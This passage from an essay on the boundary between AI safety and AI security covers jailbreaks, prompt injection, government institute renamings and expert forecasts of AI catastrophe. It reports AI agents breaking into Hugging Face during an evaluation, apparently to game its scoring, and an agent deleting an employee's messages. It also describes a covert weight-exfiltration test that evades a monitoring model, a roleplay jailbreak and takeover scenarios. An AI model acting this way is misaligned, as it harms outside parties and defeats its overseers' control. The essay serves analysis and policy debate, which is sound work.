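Qi and colleagues warn against using that standard for everything. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence for image classifiers still gave substantial protection against ordinary image distortions, even though attackers had already bypassed it. Similarly, a safeguard that a determined user can get around may still protect the many users who never try, so whether it "works" depends on the threat model.

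The two kinds of work also produce different evidence. According to Zhao, safety engineers list hazards and measure failure rates, while security engineers describe attackers, map their possible routes and test whether the defences block them. He gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that it has a countermeasure for every hazard they have identified. If an attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road, the makers' argument fails, even if they handled every listed hazard correctly. A reviewer who thinks only about accidents might ask whether the list is complete and never ask for evidence that the update check is sound.

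### The argument from intent

Lin and colleagues don't set out their case for the intent line as a formal argument, but it seems to need five premises:

1. For any harm that involves an AI system, either some person intended it or nobody did.
2. The people responsible for the system can tell which, early enough to choose a defence.
3. Intended harm comes about through an attack on the AI system.
4. Attacks call for different methods from accidents.
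5. A field should be defined by its methods.

Therefore AI safety should deal with unintended harm, and AI security with deliberate attacks.

The claim that attacks call for different methods has the strongest support, from both the checksum and the email assistants. Defining a field by its methods is a choice, and one could reasonably define it by what it protects instead, as Qi and colleagues do. The other premises run into problems when applied to particular cases, though they seem harmless in the abstract.

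### Five hard cases

In the first case, a user jailbreaks a chatbot, asks it how to build a bomb, and gets instructions that wouldn't work. Qi and colleagues report that critics use such examples to argue that jailbreaks pose no practical danger, and respond that the safeguard is a part of the system worth protecting, so breaking it is a security failure whatever the chatbot's output. Cryptographers similarly test whether a cipher can be broken, regardless of the message's content.

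The direction test classifies this case as a failure of security but not of safety. The intent test also makes it a security matter, because the user attacked the system on purpose. But the case doesn't fit the intent test neatly, because that test sorts harms by whether anyone intended them, and here there was no harm.

Qi and colleagues care mainly because models will improve, and the same trick may then produce something usable. This reasoning has held up fairly well. In July 2026, Rescorla judged that existing models were already capable enough to be useful to attackers, for instance in sophisticated cyberattacks. A critic can still reply that a safeguard is worth only as much as the harm it prevents, and that researchers who study safeguards without considering that harm may spend years on attacks that would never hurt anyone.

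The second case is the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection, which people often confuse. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who uses prompt injection to make a model bypass its own filters and write malicious code. In Rescorla's terms, that sounds more like jailbreaking, in which a customer attacks the provider's restrictions on the model. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that turns the system against the customer.

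Jailbreaking and prompt injection are both deliberate, so both count as security by intent. Judged by direction, both begin with an attack on the system and differ in who gets hurt. But they need different defences. The provider can defend against jailbreaking by training the model to refuse and by filtering its inputs and outputs. The hospitals can defend against prompt injection by limiting which records their assistant can open, which also guards against accidents. The premise about methods is therefore too simple, because two attacks may need different methods and one method may work against both an attack and an accident.

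Open-weight models further complicate the distinction between safety and security. Rescorla notes that someone who downloads such a model can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. That person has defeated the developer's safeguards, but on their own copy and their own computer, so it is hard to say whose system they have attacked.

Third, some users are merely curious. Qi and colleagues discuss people who feed hostile inputs to a system out of curiosity or for fun, and mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which turned offensive within 16 hours of its release in 2016. Such users want the bad output but may not want to hurt anyone. Rescorla adds users who don't know what limits the provider has set. Because models sometimes refuse harmless requests, people also learn to push back, for example by saying that they will lose their job if the chatbot doesn't help. The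 provider sees only that sentence, so it can't tell whether an anxious employee or a fraudster typed it.

This casts doubt on the premise that the people responsible can tell what someone intended. Classifying failures by the direction of harm helps a little. If Tay insults a reader, that is a safety failure whatever the user intended. But Qi and colleagues' account of security requires malicious outsiders, so whether security also failed still depends on the user's motive. They concede a grey area.

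Lin and colleagues could reasonably reply that a bank can decide to lock its vault knowing only that some visitors would rob it. A developer can likewise assume that some users are hostile and prepare for the worst of them. This makes intent a workable basis for planning defences, but it doesn't help anyone who has to classify a particular incident as "safety" or "security".

Whether a failure is classed as a safety or a security problem can affect who is legally liable. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company might be liable if it built no safeguards and its model caused harm. If it followed best practice and users got around the safeguards, the users' actions might relieve it of responsibility. They stress that the law here is unsettled.

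In the fourth case, a criminal uses a model as its makers intended. He asks for a polite business letter in good French, gets one, and uses it to defraud a pensioner. He hasn't bypassed any safeguard, and there was no reason for the model to refuse.

Lin and colleagues' definitions don't cover his case. It isn't a safety failure, because the harm was intended, and it isn't a security failure, because nobody attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations. They do list intentional misuse under security when they discuss chatbots, but their definition covers it only if the user attacks one of those. The case contradicts the premise that intended harm comes from an attack on the AI system. If cases are classified by the direction of harm, his is a safety problem, because the harm runs outward from the system.

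If the definition of security covered every deliberate misuse, security teams would be responsible for harm that protecting the model could not prevent. It is also not always clear whether a user has attacked a model or simply asked it for something in a roundabout way. Rescorla repeats an example from Kang and colleagues in which a user asks a chatbot about a character in a novel, a very convincing employee of a ticket company. The user then says that the character works in marketing, and finally that the character is about to write to a customer and ask for her credit card details. The opening requests would be harmless if they came from a novelist.

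The last case is an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems without anyone asking it to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary security breach, because its defenders have to keep out intruders, whether people or programs. OpenAI's own system had harmed someone else, so for OpenAI it was a safety failure if we classify incidents by the direction of harm. That direction therefore depends on whose system we are considering.

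If intent separates security from safety, the break-in is a safety failure too, provided no person wanted it. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, and the adversaries they list, such as hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, are all people. Rescorla also counts harm by an agent as a safety issue when nobody involved is malicious. His milder example is an agent that started deleting all the messages of a Meta employee who works on alignment. But someone who thinks an agent's own goals amount to intent would call the agent an adversary and the break-in an attack.

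The field may not need to settle whether an agent can intend anything. An attacker defeats defenses that work on average because he searches for rare weaknesses, and an agent that tries one route after another can do the same. Defending against such an agent requires worst-case reasoning even if every person involved meant well. This is the most serious difficulty for the intent argument, which ties the methods that will work to whether a person meant harm.

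### Does one contain the other?

Some people avoid drawing a line between safety and security by putting one inside the other. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) calls safety "the umbrella system property", which covers preventing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". It defines security more narrowly, as protecting the system and its assets from attackers. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also took a broad view of safety, counting "being used for nefarious purposes" among the things a safe system avoids.

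The French letter and the Hugging Face break-in fit this framework well, since both come under safety. The useless bomb instructions fit less well, because the safeguard failed but nothing unacceptable followed. The framework's wording is only that security failures "often" cause safety harms. If some don't, part of security falls outside safety.

Thacker, in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, does the opposite and uses "AI security" as the overarching term. He uses it to cover alignment, which he describes as preventing AI from killing us, and AI safety, which he describes as preventing it from saying harmful things. He also proposes narrower names for protecting models, the applications built on them and the software projects that deploy them. He wants the terms to help students find the right material and job applicants understand what they are applying for. He adds that the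 terms could change.

Taken literally, Thacker's claim conflicts with the view that security needs an adversary. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and no attacker caused the mistake, it isn't a security failure in Lin and colleagues' sense. But Thacker is naming a field, and a field often includes work that its name doesn't strictly describe. The agentic framework defines a property of a system, so to that extent the two claims are about different things.

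Confusion also comes from the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe", which Zhao discusses. If the slogan is true, every safe system is also secure, so the safe systems are a smaller group within the secure ones. But an engineer has to solve more problems to make a system safe than to make it secure, because safety involves preventing accidents as well as solving all the security problems. Which category contains the other therefore depends on whether one counts systems or problems. Zhao takes the slogan to mean that a security problem can defeat an argument that a system is safe, which doesn't make safety and security the same thing.

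Safety and security can conflict. Ruault, Kolski and colleagues (2016), in *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes*, use Piètre-Cambacédès's example of a building whose doors should stay open in an accident so that people can get out, but stay shut against intruders. Li and Hankin describe a hypothetical pipeline whose pump and valve must switch off when a sensor reports an abnormal reading. If an attacker jams the connections, a backup mechanism switches them off. In another version, a security patch accidentally blocks the backup, so it fails too.

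Li and Hankin list conflict as one of four possible relations between safety and security. The others are that one depends on the other, that they strengthen each other, and that they have nothing to do with each other. An engineer who wants to know which of these holds has to assess safety and security separately first. Zhao gives a similar answer to people who ask why anyone should separate two things that are so intertwined. Causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine, he says, and doctors still need to tell them apart. (He is writing for speakers of Chinese, which uses one word for both safety and security.)

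Umbrella terms also carry a practical risk, because readers may not know what they cover. Qi and colleagues imagine academics calling for "AI safety" rules that they assume will cover attacks, while the officials writing the rules think only of accidents. A similar gap can arise in research funding. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. Developers' own documents can also give safety far more attention than security. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a language model by Touvron and colleagues and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of AI.

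Medical devices needed separate attention to attacks even though a safety process was already in place. American manufacturers had to follow a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress required them by law to do so.

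## How governments use the word "security"

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, an AI security institute would protect AI systems from attackers. But when the government announced the new name, it warned of criminals and hostile states using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or abuse children. The AI system may work perfectly well in all of these cases. The government wanted to protect the country and its citizens from what someone could do with it.

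Most specialists use the word differently. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published the same month, reported that experts generally agreed on a definition close to Lin and colleagues'. The British government also had a phrase for that kind of protection, "the cyber security of AI". Ministers used it when they told the UK Parliament about a code of practice on the subject, which came from the same department as the institute.

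### What changed at the British institute

The original remit was wide. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper, put both safety and security in scope and set four subjects for early tests:

- whether a model helps malicious people, for example with cybercrime or weapons;
- effects on society, including biased answers, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy;
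- how well a system's safeguards hold up when someone tries to break them;
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, work more closely with defence scientists and the intelligence community, and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

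Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the name better described the institute's focus on serious risks and matched what the public expected of such a body. He also said that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination.

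The government's own statements don't make clear whether it meant to change anything. The press release made national security and protection from crime founding principles of British AI policy "from today", but in it Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". By 24 February, a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), described national security as a continuing principle and the new name as a better fit for what the team had always done. The founding paper supports that account for weapons and cyberattacks but not for bias, which the paper covered and which the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had also put within the remit in 2023.

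The staff's later work is better evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, covers six areas of risk. Three concern misuse: cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime. The other three are autonomous systems, AI's influence on people's opinions and behaviour, and society's ability to cope as AI spreads. For autonomous systems, the institute built a set of 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. One task involves no criminal or foreign agent; the model has to do a legitimate job while secretly copying a model's weights out, without a second model noticing. Kyle had allowed for such risks in his letter, warning that some might come "from the models themselves".

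The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications, shows the same mixture continuing to late 2026. It includes tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a study of chatbots and voters, and even a pilot study of whether AI makes office workers more productive. When AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own cyber tests in 2026, the institute investigated this as a failure of alignment. It has also funded alignment research elsewhere. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million in February 2026, although the institute doesn't expect to run a similar programme again that year.

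Bias is absent from that list, as Kyle said it would be, but no title or summary from before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination either. The renaming therefore seems to have ended a promise to study bias more than a large body of published work on it. A list of blog posts is a rough guide, though, since it leaves out budgets, staff time and anything secret.

### Narrower or broader?

Observers disagreed about how the institute's focus had changed. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, described a potentially dangerous narrowing. It argued that the institute would now look only at harms with a clear perpetrator, and ignore systems that fail or deceive people without anyone telling them to. It compared this to checking who is flying an aeroplane without checking the aeroplane. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’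 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected instead that the government had cut bias from the remit without a clear plan for dealing with it elsewhere.

By contrast, the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of government policies, links the new name to a broader mandate that added cyber threats and hostile uses of AI to the original testing of models.

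The claim that the renaming broadened the institute's remit is the hardest reading to defend, because the 2023 paper already covered cybercrime and weapons. The entry also dates the renaming to January. The Center for AI Policy wrote on the day of the announcement, before Kyle's letter and the research agenda, and feared that the institute would keep only its work on misuse, which has not happened. Birtwistle was right about bias, and his question has since become harder to answer. In July 2026 the government broke up Kyle's old department. According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The fact sheet does not list where the fairness programmes that were supposed to make up for the narrower remit will go.

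### Three other new names

The American institute dropped "safety" from its name but did not add "security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security", then promised that AI systems would meet national security standards.

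CAISI's tasks include testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", looking for back doors in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Loss of control isn't on the list, which makes CAISI more different from the British institute than their names suggest. Commentators again disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same core mission under a new name. Both have a point, since CAISI still tests for dangerous capabilities, but its job now includes promoting American industry.

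The international network of these institutes was next to drop "safety" from its name. Ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, had launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of the technology. The new name describes the members' work but not its purpose. That may well suit a group in which one member has "security" in its title, another has "innovation", and Australia, a founding member, now has an "AI Safety Institute".

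The last change was to the "AI" in "AI security". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged and gives the new term the old term's legal definition, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which would include the spam filters of 2004.

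"Superintelligence" usually means a mind far beyond any human one, so an official who writes about "SI security" could now be referring to such a mind or to a spam filter. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that departments use both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence", sometimes on one web page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

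### What calling something a security issue does

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, 1998) sets out a political science theory of a process it calls securitisation. Suppose a mayor announces that a flood will destroy the town, so the council must be free to seize private boats without a hearing. The mayor is the speaker, the flood is the threat, and the town, whose survival is at stake, is the referent object. The seizures are the exceptional measures, which people would not normally tolerate, and the townspeople are the audience. If they refuse to hand over their boats, the mayor has made a "securitising move" but has not securitised the flood.

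Securitisation theory does not cover whether a danger is real. A speaker can securitise an imaginary danger or fail to securitise a real one. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about budgets and laws, because an emergency tends to end that debate early.

Kyle's announcement has most of the parts the theory describes. He spoke as a minister at a security conference, and in the theory a speaker's authority is one of the things that make an audience listen. The threat was people who would turn AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and the referent object was those institutions and the citizens who live under them. His audience included allied governments, Parliament and the British public.

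The exceptional measures are harder to find. A government can rename an office and set up a crime team under its ordinary powers, and the institute kept testing companies' models through voluntary partnerships. So Kyle used the language of security but stayed within normal politics.

According to Giella, Senator Bernie Sanders went further in the first week of December 2026, declaring AI a national emergency and calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The speaker, the threat and the drastic measure are clear, but Congress, the audience that matters, has not agreed. Even if Congress passed a ban through its usual debates and votes, that would be a severe law rather than a suspension of the rules.

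An audience can also accept one threat and reject another. In October 2026 Trump set up a body that reports directly to him to keep the United States ahead in AI, and named the director of national intelligence as the official in charge of AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* also reports that he had called warnings about AI a hoax and dismissed the head of Anthropic's concerns about loss of control. In both cases someone was telling the president that AI was dangerous, but the referent object was America's lead over its rivals in the first and people's control over their machines in the second. Someone who hears only that Washington "takes AI security seriously" can't tell which threat it has accepted.

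The audience is also the weakest part of the theory. Thierry Balzacq and other critics have complained that Buzan and his co-authors were vague about who has to be persuaded and how to tell whether they have been. Britain held no vote on the renaming, so one could argue either that the public accepted it or that hardly anyone noticed.

### The case for the security frame

Supporters of the "security" frame expect it to bring money, access and attention. Britain's AI Security Institute has plenty of all three. Its *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and access to leading models before their release. It is less clear that the institute has these because of the word "security", since in 2023, when it still had its old name, the government already said it was investing more than any other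 nation in the safety of advanced AI.

The argument about access to secret information is better. Testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon requires knowing how such weapons work, which governments keep secret. This is one reason, according to the founding paper, that only governments can run some tests. Intelligence agencies will probably help an institute more readily if they regard it as one of their own.

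A security remit also defines what staff should leave out. "Safety" had become so broad that it could cover almost any complaint about a chatbot, including some that divide political parties. Chris Sestito, who runs HiddenLayer, told Axios in February 2025 that he feared people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. Four months later, Lutnick was using the word "censorship". An institute that says it works on bioweapons and fraud is harder to attack in this way, and it can still study alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute now describes even alignment in terms of security. In *Our priority research areas*, it requires researchers applying for funding to ask how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security".

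### The case against it

Secrecy is the most obvious drawback. The institute's agenda says that it can't publish all its methods and aims, and gives no details of its work on dangerous science. A defender would fairly answer that nobody should publish a guide to making pathogens, and that the institute does report its own agents' misbehaviour. But outsiders can't check the secret work, where mistakes could kill the most people.

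Armed forces were starting to adopt frontier models, which can be hacked and can leak their training data. Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that piecemeal or superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" might clear such models before they were ready. She asked for independent evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the renamed institute tests.

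The institute has a partial answer. Under its founding paper, it does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so strictly speaking it can't clear anything. It also depends on companies' goodwill to see models early. Britain has no body with legal powers to demand access, so for now the only alternative to testing by invitation is not testing. Khlaaf could accept all that and still point out that a general who hears that the AI Security Institute has tested a model may think the institute has certified it as safe.

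Another objection is that security talk encourages countries to race. If a government treats a rival's better model as a threat, slowing down to check its own model starts to look risky. CAISI's duties partly reflect this thinking, since it measures both the dangers of foreign AI and the state of the competition. The reply is that governments can treat something as a matter of survival and still agree to limit it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. They could do this partly because each could count the other's missiles from space, which nobody can do with model weights.

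A government that ranks dangers by their importance to national security will put social harms such as biased hiring near the bottom, because people rejected by a biased hiring program don't threaten the state or look like victims of its enemies. A defender of the British institute can say that one institute needn't do everything, and that it kept its work on persuasion and on society's resilience, but this defense works only if someone else takes over the work it gives up.

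### The encryption dispute

The American government has been through a similar argument before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. Its officials argued that if everyone could scramble messages, spies and criminals would escape surveillance. Companies could in general export products only with short keys, typically of 40 bits, which allow

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

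possible keys. A machine that tries a billion keys a second gets through them all in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the work, so with a 128-bit key the same machine would need about $10^{22}$ years.

In 1993 the White House also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two government agencies each held half of the key. Police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Every call carried a data field that identified the chip to the police, and a receiving chip would not work unless the field passed a 16-bit check. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could try random fields until one passed, which takes about $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ tries on average. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the police couldn't use the field to identify the chip.

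In the terms of Buzan and his co-authors, the speakers had authority and a plausible threat, but much of the audience rejected their argument. Opponents also argued from security, saying that banks, companies and ordinary people needed strong encryption to keep thieves out. Few people bought Clipper devices, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the export rules.

The rules were meant to protect American security, but they were still exposing Americans to thieves 15 years after their repeal. Many web servers had kept supporting the weak "export" keys they once needed for foreign customers. In *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), Beurdouche and colleagues described an attack in which someone between a browser and a website tricks both into using such a key. By then, breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing time.

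Critics of treating AI as a security issue can argue from this that officials may protect the state's interests at the expense of everyone else's security, and that secrecy makes officials' mistakes harder to find. The NSA, for example, kept Clipper's cipher secret. A rule that let only a few approved bodies use the best models for finding software flaws might similarly leave everyone else's flaws unrepaired.

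The comparison with encryption has limits. A campaigner could export an encryption program by printing it in a book and posting it abroad. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money and computing hardware, so a government has a better chance of controlling who gets one, at least until somebody publishes or steals the weights. A model that can design a pathogen also endangers people who don't use it, whereas strong encryption mainly protects its user.

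### One word for both

Chinese uses the same word, *ānquán*, for safety and security. The obvious translation of both "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" is therefore *réngōng zhìnéng ānquán yánjiūsuǒ*. A Chinese newspaper reporting the name change would have to explain it or use a rarer word such as *ānbǎo*, which suggests guards and police protection.

A translator working from Chinese into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" for *ānquán*. The neighbouring word often settles it, as in *guójiā ānquán* (national security) and *shípǐn ānquán* (food safety), but "AI *ānquán*" could be either. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a framework for governing AI risks, with its own English version. That version translates *ānquán* as "safety" in the title, but as "security" in the committee's name ("Cybersecurity") and in the first principle, which calls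 for equal emphasis on "development and security". "Security" would have been no more accurate in the title, because the framework covers biased output, the theft of models and AI that escapes human control.

Translators can also disagree about how to translate *ānquán*. In 2024 the same committee issued basic *ānquán* requirements for chatbots and similar services. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated them as "Basic Safety Requirements", but the English title of the national standard that followed in 2025 uses "basic security requirements". Much of the 2024 document is about what a chatbot may say. Providers have to screen for discrimination and for content that threatens the socialist system. An American reader would probably call the first requirement a matter of ethics and the second censorship.

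The Center for AI Policy says that English is one of the few languages to separate safety from security. German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Italian *sicurezza* each cover both. French has two words, but their meanings vary by industry. In aviation, *sécurité* concerns accidents and *sûreté* concerns attacks, while in nuclear power *sûreté* concerns accidents and *sécurité* includes attacks.

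Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which can make international agreements easier to sign. China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Delegates working in Chinese did not have to decide whether the summit's title referred to accidents or attacks.

The ambiguity would cause trouble in a binding agreement. A treaty on reporting "AI *ānquán* incidents" would have the same weakness as a law that made companies report undefined "AI security incidents", and translation would add to the confusion. If the English text said "AI safety incidents", Britain might report an agent that broke into a company's computers and China a chatbot that spread a political rumour, and each might believe it had complied. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties,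 if two equally valid texts differ and the usual methods of interpretation don't settle the matter, the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose applies. That won't help much if the two governments had different purposes. They would do better to specify which events they mean, since a description such as "someone copied the weights" keeps more or less the same meaning in translation.

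## What researchers disagree about when they disagree about long-term risk

Two governments could agree exactly which AI incidents to report and still expect very different ones. Researchers are in the same position. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about zero. ("Long-term" is an awkward word for something that might happen by 2036. It refers to dangers from AI more capable than today's, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low.)

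The two men may disagree about the odds, but they may also have different catastrophes in mind, expect powerful AI at different times, or accept different things as evidence. People also disagree about which side has to prove its case, and about how much it matters that extinction would prevent later generations from being born.

### Takeover, slow decline and misuse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could ruin humanity's future. On the "decisive" hypothesis, one abrupt event ruins it. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks of existential catastrophe this way, as the single moment at which humanity failed. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine has a reason to get rid of people, even without any hostility toward them, because they might switch it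 off and then there would be fewer paperclips. Almost any goal gives a machine similar reasons to keep running and gather resources, an idea called instrumental convergence.

Kasirzadeh defends the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up, without any machine taking over, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which nobody recovers. For example, in a country where forged videos have destroyed trust in the news and automated fraud has made people nervous about their banks, a blackout that would once have meant a bad week might set off bank runs and riots.

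The two hypotheses overlap more than their names suggest, because Kasirzadeh's version also ends with a trigger, which Ord could call the decisive moment. They differ mainly in what people would have to prevent. If the danger is a takeover, people would have to align or contain the most capable systems. If it is slow decline, existential risk also includes fraud, forged videos and, in a very small way, the hospitals' leaky email assistant. Kasirzadeh hopes that this view could reconcile people who study social harms with people who study extinction. The weakest step in the argument for slow decline is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, so anyone who expects a slow decline still has to explain why societies would not recover from this collapse.

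Other researchers worry more about what people will do with AI. Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, fears that it will help someone develop a dangerous pathogen, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and most of them saw the main dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. But about 64% of those surveyed also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so some of them took both kinds of risk seriously.

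One scenario can also combine the two. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said he could imagine a superintelligent system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. This would resemble misuse because a person would carry out the plan, but the system would have devised it.

### How likely

People in the field call their personal probability of an existential catastrophe from AI their "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates that run from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Estimates can differ in the period and the kinds of disaster they cover. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate",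 according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). This could be consistent with his 50% estimate if that one covers a longer period or a broader set of disasters.

In surveys, at least, many people answer the same question. The latest large one comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run the series since 2016. The group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the main question on risk was how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

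The median's doubling from 5% to 10% may reflect only a small change of opinion. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if a few more had answered 5%, the median might not have moved.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about one in ten. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 51% are about 760 people, or just under 4% of the addresses. The rest of the profession may be more or less worried than the respondents. AI Impacts also thinks it probably reached too few people at the frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues.

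In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, argued about it, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group gave 20% and the sceptics 0.12%, and that neither side moved much. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery. The institute recruited these people because they disagreed, so the study doesn't measure how common either opinion is.

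That exercise is now history, since the participants finished before most of today's systems existed. The institute has since set up the panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe, with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work. It also questions superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for slow and rapid progress, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without either assumption:

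| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption about progress | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The institute chose its experts, and only 264 of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth rounds.

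These figures can't be compared directly with the 10% from AI Impacts because the panel defines catastrophe differently. Only the AI Impacts definition includes machines taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone. The panel's definition includes a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild, which AI Impacts probably would not count.

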